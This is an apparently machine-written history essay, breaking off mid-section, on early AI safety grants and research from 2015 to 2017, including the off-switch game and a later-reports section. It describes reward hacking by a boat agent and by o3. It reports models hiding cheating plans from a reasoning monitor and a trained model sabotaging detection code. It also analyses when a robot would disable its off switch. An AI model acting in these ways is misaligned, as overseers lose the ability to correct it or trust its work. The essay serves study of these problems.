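The signatories of the open letter had said that researchers could start work on making AI beneficial right away, and within days Elon Musk had given $10 million to fund it. CSER (2015) reported on 15 January 2015 that most of the money was for technical work on AI, and the rest for related work in fields such as law and economics. By the end of 2016, researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI had published definitions, theorems and a working example of a machine with a badly specified goal, which readers could find useful without believing in superintelligence.

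### The first grants

Musk cited the letter to explain his gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, adding that he agreed with them. Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 to Musk's gift.

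The Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants on 1 July 2015. Its annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, and a later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives it as $6.5 million. The amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. Of the grants, 32 funded research projects, at an average of about $149,000 each, and four funded conferences and training programmes. The remaining grant, by far the largest at $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy.

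Six of the research projects were squarely about giving machines the right goals or keeping those goals open to correction.

| Project leader | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Inferring what people want from what they do |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Machines that do not resist changes to their goals, among other problems |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Learning the preferences of people who procrastinate and plan badly |
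| Daniel Weld, Washington | $200,000 | Planning software that can recognise harmful side effects |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Machines that do what a human overseer would have chosen |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | $20,000 | Learning moral concepts in the way people do |

Together these six received $1.09 million, less than Bostrom's centre received on its own. Another five projects were less directly about values, including one by Vincent Conitzer on moral judgement and one by Francesca Rossi on ethical principles in group decisions. Counting them raises the total to $1.96 million, or 29 per cent of all the money awarded. Most of the other projects concerned software reliability, law, weapons or the economy. Thomas Dietterich, for example, received $200,000 to study how a system can act cautiously when it encounters something its designers did not anticipate.

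A few grants addressed Bostrom's more speculative claims. Bart Selman received $24,950 to estimate how quickly machines might pass the human level, using computational complexity theory. But FLI generally spread the money widely. Open Philanthropy later reported that some applicants had worried about the make-up of the review panel, or about a decision to cut the average grant to fund more projects. Spreading the money gave many established researchers a reason to work on safety, but few received enough to build a research group around it.

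When he announced the grants, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Ng and Etzioni said much the same about superintelligence.

### OpenAI and the Berkeley centre

Bostrom's book also had some influence on OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015. That February, Altman had recommended the book on his blog as the best thing he had seen on superhuman machine intelligence, which he called probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's founding announcement was much milder. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, but they did not mention Bostrom or superintelligence.

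The connection is closer at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell launched in August 2016 to work on his own version of the argument. Open Philanthropy, whose grant established the centre, listed value alignment among the topics the centre might study. Selman was one of the collaborators. The centre and FLI both helped fund the two Berkeley papers described below.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

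*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did the most to make the subject respectable in machine learning. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one, Christiano, had an FLI grant. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of a real AI system. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

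| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | The objective leaves out things people care about |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A trick satisfies the objective but defeats its purpose |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers | People cannot check every decision carefully |
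| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trial and error |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap | The robot meets things that were absent from its training |

Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", only side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. A robot that breaks a vase illustrates Russell's point about variables missing from an objective, and one that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess is a small case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. The other three problems can arise even when the designers know exactly what they want. Much of the paper was familiar to its readers because researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift.

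Amodei and colleagues showed how the obvious remedies fail. The designers might penalise the robot according to how far the room has moved from its original state, but if somebody then puts down a cup of coffee, the robot can reduce its penalty by taking it away. The designers might instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

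Another idea was to penalise an agent's influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. An agent with such a penalty might also break a vase now so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

On reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that bad objectives have general causes beyond careless slips by individual designers. One cause is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose an office manager notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on the days when it cleans well, and decides to reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Another cause is that every reward has to be computed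 somewhere, by a sensor, a circuit or a person, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it. If the reward depends on a person, the agent has an incentive to "coerce or harm them", which is the closest the paper comes to Bostrom's scenarios.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, with the system stopped as soon as it exploits one. The paper warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and cause harm in other ways. Bostrom had raised the same difficulty about testing any system clever enough to recognise a test.

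In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei and his colleagues cited *Superintelligence* when they noted that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective. They wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. They thought that doing so could lead to needless and imprecise speculation, and cited Davis's review of the book among the critics who had said so. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to judge, but thought it prudent to develop methods that would still work as systems became more powerful.

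A sceptic like Ng, who saw no productive way to work on superintelligence, would have found it hard to make the same objection to experiments with a simulated robot avoiding vases. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends each discussion with experiments that a graduate student could try. Amodei and colleagues accepted that engineers could usually find and correct such faults in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm. Experiments on those systems could show that objectives go wrong and help people prevent it, but they could not show whether a much more capable machine would let anyone correct it, which was the part of Bostrom's case that worried him most.

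### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues wanted to avoid writing down the objective at all. Their paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), cites Bostrom on the long-term importance of value alignment. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behaviour, has two faults as a way to align machines. A robot that copied its owner's goals might learn to want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain things and show it where the coffee is kept.

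The Berkeley group therefore described a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world and act, and the state changes. They receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity *θ* (theta) representing what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it revises as it watches the human. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn *θ*.

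"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a paperclip example, as Bostrom did, but with far fewer paperclips. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The robot initially considers every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she acts this way concludes that *θ* is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, about 4 more, although her own turn yields 0.02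 less.

The same calculation shows when teaching is worthwhile. If she makes two staples, the robot adds 90 more, for a total of 92(1 − *θ*), and if she makes one of each, the total is 51. These are equal when *θ* is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever *θ* lies between about 0.446 and 0.554. A person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach, and that a robot that assumes they aren't teaching will misinterpret their behaviour.

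They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. A program played the human demonstrator. When it ignored the robot, it went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When it took the robot's learning into account, it also visited other good places, and the robot did better on every measure. The experiment tested the mathematics, but not whether real people teach well.

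The paper partly resolves the tension in Russell's phrase "provably aligned", because it is possible to prove things about a machine that is trying to learn human values without stating those values exactly. But the proofs assume that the human has a fixed set of preferences and knows what they are, which Evans's project did not take for granted. They also assume that the human and the machine can agree on a strategy in advance, which the paper acknowledges is infeasible in practice. The designer must still describe correctly how people's behaviour reveals what they value.

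### When a robot would accept being switched off

In November 2016 the same four researchers applied this approach to the off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They took up a claim they traced to an interview with Facebook's AI expert, that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to protect itself. Omohundro and Russell had argued the opposite. The paper replaced these informal arguments with a small decision problem.

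A robot is considering an action but does not know how much it would help or harm the human. It can act immediately, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait, so the human can switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which value is correct and chooses rationally.

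| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good (0.6) | Result if the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best to wait for the human's decision because she stops the action if it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Since the robot's objective is to do what is good for her, and her decision shows whether the action is good, it needs no separate rule to respect the switch.

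Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If *U* is the value of the action to a rational human, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the smaller of two quantities:

incentive = min(expected benefit when *U* > 0, expected harm when *U* < 0)

Multiplying the size of the benefit and of the harm by their probabilities gives a benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and a harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the incentive is 6. This is how much better waiting is than the next best choice, here switching off. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Earlier work by MIRI researchers had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

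The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If she lets the robot proceed half the time at random, the robot learns nothing from her choice. Waiting is then worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot does better by switching itself off.

Real people fall between these extremes, and how much human error a robot will tolerate depends on how sure it is that the action is good. If the human chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is still worth 3.2 to the robot in the table, more than either alternative. A more confident robot might give the action a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20. For this robot, acting at once is worth 7, while waiting is worth 9 with a perfect human but only 6.8 with one who errs one time in five. It will therefore bypass the switch when the human errs that often. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass the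 switch if the human has any chance of making a mistake.

For beliefs that follow a bell curve, the paper expresses the trade-off in one formula:

incentive = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

Here *μ* is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and *σ*² is the variance of its belief, a measure of its uncertainty. *S* measures how sharply the human's willingness to let the robot proceed rises with the true value, and *C* is the probability that she overrides its best guess. The robot has more reason to leave the off switch working when it is uncertain and the human judges well, and less when it holds a strong opinion and she often overrules it.

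A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, which should not let the child shut it off. The car gets this right because it trusts its own judgment over its passenger's, but a badly designed robot could reason the same way about a competent adult.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

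A more serious weakness is that the human is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot in the table could find out the truth for itself without any loss, and the human errs one time in 20. Waiting for her is then worth 5.3, while disabling the switch, finding out the answer and acting on it is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. It matters a good deal for Bostrom's argument, because a superintelligence might learn more about people's interests than it could by asking them. People might not mind if it had learned correctly, but if its beliefs about them were wrong from the start, it would disable the switch just as confidently and they could not correct it.

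The theorem also assumes that designers can build a robot whose only aim is the human's benefit, and Bostrom's critics and defenders disagreed about whether they could. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that instrumental convergence has an exception that engineers might aim for, but it doesn't show how to build such a robot, and it models a single decision rather than a long relationship. The paper gave other researchers a definite model to work on. Within a year, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had restated that model in a standard form from economics, in which Nature first chooses the value of the action and only the human sees the choice.

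### The boat that did not finish the race

In December 2016, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a real and easily understood example of reward hacking in an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

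The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The agent maximised the score its designers had given it, and did so better than people did. The points had worked well enough for human players because they already wanted to win the race. DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as a known hazard of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards are safe if moving away from the goal takes back whatever the agent gained by moving towards it, so that going in a circle gains nothing. The targets in the lagoon gave points again on every lap, so the agent could keep gaining by circling.

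The boat example supports Bostrom's claims that a sensible-looking objective can go badly wrong and that more skill at pursuing it makes things worse. It is not evidence that such a failure would be permanent, because this one was harmless and obvious, and the boat had no means of stopping anyone from changing its reward.

OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of their behaviour. It also suggested training an agent on many similar games to give it a common-sense idea of the goal, but warned that this could mislead the agent. An agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving a real road as a minor matter. Learning from ratings later became a standard step in training chatbots. It removes the need to write an objective by hand, but it rewards a model for producing whatever impresses the people who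 rate it.

### Exploited rewards since 2016

In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues had suggested testing agents in toy worlds full of things to avoid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided a set of such worlds, covering side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration, among other problems. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they could see, but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The paper calls this unsurprising, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling such problems. The failures are therefore little evidence of how hard the problems are to solve, but the tests gave researchers a common way to measure progress.

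A theorem from 2022 suggests that careful design alone will not remove the problem. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if an agent can never raise its score on one while lowering its score on the other. If the agent can choose at random between ways of behaving, a pair is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one reward is constant.

For example, suppose that in a boat race sinking is worth 0, finishing last is worth 1 and winning is worth 10, but the scoring system awards them 0, 9 and 10. The scores rank the three results correctly, so they look safe. A boat that wins half its races and sinks in the other half averages 5 in both true value and score. If it changes to finishing last every time, its score rises to 9 and its true value falls to 1. An agent that found the best strategy would still win every race, so the theorem shows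 that an agent's score can rise while its true value falls if it is still learning. It does not show that this always happens or that the harm must be large.

By 2025, the same fault had appeared in commercial language models. METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, where it could read the scoring code, but in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks, where it usually could not. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it found and returned the answer that the grader had already computed. Unlike the boat, these models can inspect the system that evaluates them. Amodei and colleagues had treated this in 2016 as a problem for more capable agents.

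The fault was also harder to correct than the boat's, because training can teach a model to hide the evidence that a fix relies on. In March 2025, OpenAI reported using a second model to read the written reasoning of a model in training, which often included plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

Anthropic found a more direct connection with Bostrom's fears in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. They had arranged for the model to learn the cheats,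 so this figure does not measure how often ordinary models do this. When they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

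## What professional panels and official reports said

A few research groups turned Bostrom's warning into technical problems. Meanwhile, between June 2015 and January 2017, a Washington think tank, AAAI, a Stanford study panel, the White House and FLI were deciding what to tell the public and governments about it. Most of them asked what AI would do in the next 15 or 20 years, whereas Bostrom had put no date on his warning.

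### A debate and a prize

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) campaigns for governments and companies to adopt new technology faster. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* summarizes a debate the foundation held in June 2015. Three of the speakers were AI or robotics researchers: Stuart Russell, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. The others were Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president.

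Soares said AI could be catastrophic if people handled it poorly. Russell thought the outcome depended on what people did beforehand, and added that giving machines the right goals would be hard when people don't always agree about values. Veloso thought the benefits of most technologies outweigh their risks, but she wanted more money for research on building in protections. Arkin asked the public to judge AI by the problems people would use it for. Atkinson agreed that safety work should start now, but warned that "doomsday scenarios" might dry up research funds or provoke a backlash.

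Their estimates of when machines might reach the worrying level ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally agreed that researchers should consider how to make machines perform as designed, without unintended consequences. Thousands of people had signed much the same statement in FLI's open letter that January.

Atkinson therefore objected to the publicity. In December, ITIF (2015) nominated ten candidates for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early 19th century. The candidates included campaigners against "killer robots", states that banned red-light cameras, and "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. On 19 January, ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of a public vote. Anyone could vote, so the result does not show what AI researchers thought.

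Atkinson named only Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. He said it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. He objected to phrases like "summoning the demon", which he thought would frighten policymakers and reduce support for the field. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from the Association for Computing Machinery's Ubiquity, called the whole exercise "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good.

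Atkinson's fear about funding has not come true. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that investment in data centres and chips has since surpassed earlier booms. The warnings may have discouraged some funders, but the field as a whole was not short of money.

### Bostrom in Phoenix

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix to an audience of mostly computer scientists. Conitzer, who was there, could not recall a more controversial speaker at the conference in recent years. Some researchers complained on social media that speaking there gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged their colleagues to keep an open mind, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed most people shrugged and went back to work.

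A panel on unemployment followed the talk. Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk was blissfully free of data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. The next month he began collecting data by surveying AAAI's Fellows. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

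Dietterich's question has a partial answer. Suppose an AI does all the research on improving itself, works twice as fast each time its ability doubles, and takes 12 months to double its ability the first time. How long each later doubling takes depends on how much more work it needs than the one before.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Result |
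|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Ability doubles every year |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

In the first case, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months, although physical limits would eventually apply. Researchers can estimate the ratio by measuring how much effort recent improvements have taken. But the ratio might change once machines did the work, so measuring it today could not settle the question. Instrumental convergence was easier to test, and Russell and two colleagues had already proposed experiments on it.

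Moshe Vardi of Rice University objected that it was as if, when Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA, everyone had immediately concentrated on how people might abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, since some of the current worries would surely turn out to be unfounded. But he thought the same point implied that there must also be risks nobody had noticed yet.

The later history of DNA mostly supports Vardi. Watson and Crick published in 1953, and the biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, soon after they had learned to splice genes. Waiting 22 years did no harm, because the biologists could still stop and think once they had the dangerous technique. Bostrom and his critics disagreed about whether AI researchers would get a similar pause.

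### Why the field was reluctant

Conitzer attributed the cool reception partly to the caution researchers had learned from the AI winters. He also described what the field teaches and rewards. An introductory course might spend part of a lecture on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a detailed manual. Students discuss whether anything in the room understands Chinese, and then learn to write a program that plays Connect Four. At conferences, researchers earn respect by presenting a better algorithm for an established problem.

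The other obstacle Conitzer described was that AI researchers have trouble forecasting even a few years ahead, while scientists can make reasonable forecasts about asteroids or global warming over a century. He pointed out that the end of this century was further in the future than Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which laid the foundations of computer science, was in the past.

Conitzer saw the same discomfort at a workshop in Phoenix, where he sat on a panel chaired by Max Tegmark of FLI. Tegmark asked whether the panellists would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, and nobody took up the question. When he asked whether they would want it to feel pain, some people present argued that pain might help it learn to avoid bad actions.

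This plausibly explains why researchers said so little, and it fits the laughter at Etzioni's remark. If this is right, their silence is weak evidence against Bostrom, because researchers with these habits would have avoided his subject whether or not he was correct. The habits are also reasonable, because ignoring claims that nobody can test saves a lot of effort, though it risks missing a danger that produces no data until it is too late.

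But habit cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietterich had a reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, the argument from computational complexity that he and Horvitz had published four months earlier. Conitzer was also relying on his own impression of his colleagues. He told his readers that he held one of FLI's grants. He did not know how researchers could usefully study superintelligence, but he concluded that the people who know most about AI "cannot be complacent".

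### Stanford's first panel

Horvitz proposed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) because the questions raised by AAAI's 2008–09 panel had proved too large for a single study, according to AI100. A new panel of experts reports every five years. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016.

Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel of 17. Its members included Rodney Brooks and Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence; Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference; and experts in law, economics and public policy. The panel included none of the AI researchers who had publicly argued for Bostrom's concern, such as Russell or Shanahan. Horvitz and Tom Mitchell belonged to the separate committee that set the panel's task.

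That committee asked how AI was likely to affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel covered eight areas, from transport to entertainment, and left out military uses. In 2014 Horvitz had listed the loss of control to superintelligences among the study's topics, but the panel was looking 15 years ahead, so it could address that topic only for the near future.

The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to soon. It also thought near-term systems were unlikely to choose on their own to harm people. In the overview, it went further and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

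They based the short-term finding mainly on the state of the technology. Every AI system they considered was built for a particular task, and each application took years of specialised research. They expected techniques to advance gradually, though they allowed that a small improvement could occasionally lead to a "game-changing" application. Like Atkinson, they worried that fear of AI might slow its development or drive it underground, and so hold back the work of making it safe.

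Bostrom could have accepted the finding about an imminent threat, because he had said in his preface that he was not predicting a breakthrough soon. The remark about long-term goals is more relevant to his argument, because instrumental convergence applies to machines that pursue goals into the future. The systems of 2016 hardly did this, though companies had good commercial reasons to build ones that would.

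The AI100 panel's claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible is much stronger, and it fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence. The panel wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. Engineers can increase all four, and nothing in the definition implies that they would have to stop at the human level. However, the sentence about superhuman robots begins "Unlike in the movies", so the members may have meant only the hostile robots of science fiction.

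The panel did take unintended behaviour seriously on a smaller scale. Its members pointed out that American courts generally compensate people only for foreseeable injuries, so a victim might receive nothing if an AI system does something its designers did not expect. They opposed regulating "AI" as a single thing because it has no clear definition and its risks differ by industry. They also asked for more public and private money to study AI's effects, including its safety.

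Grosz and Stone wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the panel and its parent committee wanted the report to start conversations about how society might shape and share AI. The report is therefore better evidence of what established researchers thought the public should discuss in 2016 than of how they judged Bostrom's argument.

### Stanford's third panel

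AI100's third panel published its report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author. The table compares the panel's main conclusions with those of 2016. The 2026 conclusions are as reported by Constantin and by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

| Subject | 2016 panel | 2026 panel |
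|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Does not exist | An everyday reality for millions of people |
| Pace of progress | Gradual, with no sudden jumps in technique | Unprecedented over the past five years, and few people predicted it |
| Dangers familiar from fiction | Frightening portrayals in films and novels are fictional | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" |
| Military AI | Outside the panel's task | A transformative force in active conflicts |
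| Governance | Separate rules for each industry, not for AI in general | Fragmented, with little agreement among states |

The 2016 panel described the systems of its day correctly but wrongly expected general-purpose AI to stay out of reach. It was much more confident about self-driving cars, which it thought would "soon be commonplace". General-purpose software spread first, and people still drive most cars themselves. The mistake matters for Bostrom's case because the panel's reassurance relied largely on every system having a single task.

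The second panel, from 2021, also misjudged the pace of progress, although it had five more years of evidence than Stone's panel had in 2016. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced a talk by Wooldridge that would look back at the second panel's predictions. The announcement asked why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far they could get by enlarging the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots.

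The third panel's phrase "risks once seen as pure science fiction" does not show that it took Bostrom's side, since the phrase could cover many things besides a superintelligence with a badly specified goal. The panel also thought existing ethical concerns needed more attention. Its members believed that adding data and computing power alone was reaching its limits, and they expected the next advances to come from better algorithms and from giving models more time to reason. They warned that their report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

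### The White House

On 12 October 2016 President Barack Obama's administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Government staff wrote it under a subcommittee set up that May and co-chaired by Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer. The staff drew on five public workshops and received 161 responses to a public request for comments. The report shows what officials took from the experts they heard, but it doesn't measure opinion among researchers.

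Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer wrote in the opening letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the council's conclusion that distant worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

The council argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not concerns about superintelligence were justified. Work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems would build the ability to deal with worse problems later, and the government could also fund research on long-term questions. The council thought it prudent to give some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but did not think it should drive policy.

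This argument works for any measure worth taking whether or not the danger is real, such as research on making systems do what their designers intend. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) noted that the council discussed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out only four months before. The argument fails for measures that make sense only if the danger is real, such as a limit on how capable a system anyone may build, but hardly anyone in the field was asking for such limits in 2016. The council was roughly right about the choices in front of it, but its conclusion would not hold if advanced AI came closer.

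Obama discussed Bostrom's book in an interview with Wired that autumn. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. People could use such benchmarks to see that very capable machines were coming, but not to tell whether those machines had the right goals.

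Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the council for writing that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He gave readers a quiz with two other possible comparisons, the hookah and the first appearance of life on Earth together with the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the staff knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. That is a guess about their motives, and the simpler explanation is that they believed the experts who told them general AI was decades away.

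The 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so nobody knows yet whether it is right. But halfway through that period, "very unlikely" already looks too confident. Wooldridge's panel says AI is transforming fields including mathematics and software development, which people had believed beyond its reach.

### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its second large conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 and AAAI's panel had met in 2009. More than 100 people attended, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had not attended the one in Puerto Rico.

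The organisers had collected proposals from earlier reports on AI and society, reduced them to a list of draft principles and sent the list to participants for comment. At Asilomar, small groups discussed and reworded the drafts. The organisers then surveyed everyone present and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Twenty-three passed, and six of these bear directly on Bostrom's argument:

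- **Value alignment:** designers should build highly autonomous systems so that people can be sure their goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation.
- **Capability caution:** since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- **Importance:** advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
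- **Risks:** people must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures.
- **Common good:** people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

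The last of these is very close to the Common Good Principle on Bostrom's slides in Puerto Rico. The principle on capability contradicts the Stanford panel's remark four months earlier that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

The 90 per cent rule allowed more dissent than it appears to. If exactly 90 per cent of participants had backed each principle, and the objections to each were unrelated, only about 9 per cent would have backed all 23, and about 53 per cent all six in the list above. But people who dislike one principle about superintelligence probably dislike the others too, so the real figures were likely higher. FLI also chose whom to invite, and a researcher who had resented Bostrom's appearance in Phoenix had little reason to attend.

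After the meeting, FLI opened the principles for anyone to sign, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers did, including Russell, Bengio, LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, by then research director of OpenAI. These signatures are more informative than those on the 2015 letter, because the 2017 principles treated superintelligence and extinction as proper subjects for planning, while the letter mentioned neither.

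They did not have to agree about how likely either was. LeCun had called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely the year before, but he could sign the principle on risks without changing his mind, because it requires only effort proportional to the expected impact.

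## The 2016 dispute over what experts believe

Signatures on statements of principle are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expect, because people sign for many reasons. In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. Superintelligence relied on a survey that Bostrom had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published his own survey in MIT Technology Review and argued that it refuted Bostrom's. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell soon replied in the same magazine. They said that the two surveys agreed, and that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about whether superintelligence was dangerous from a question about when it would arrive.

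### The survey behind the book

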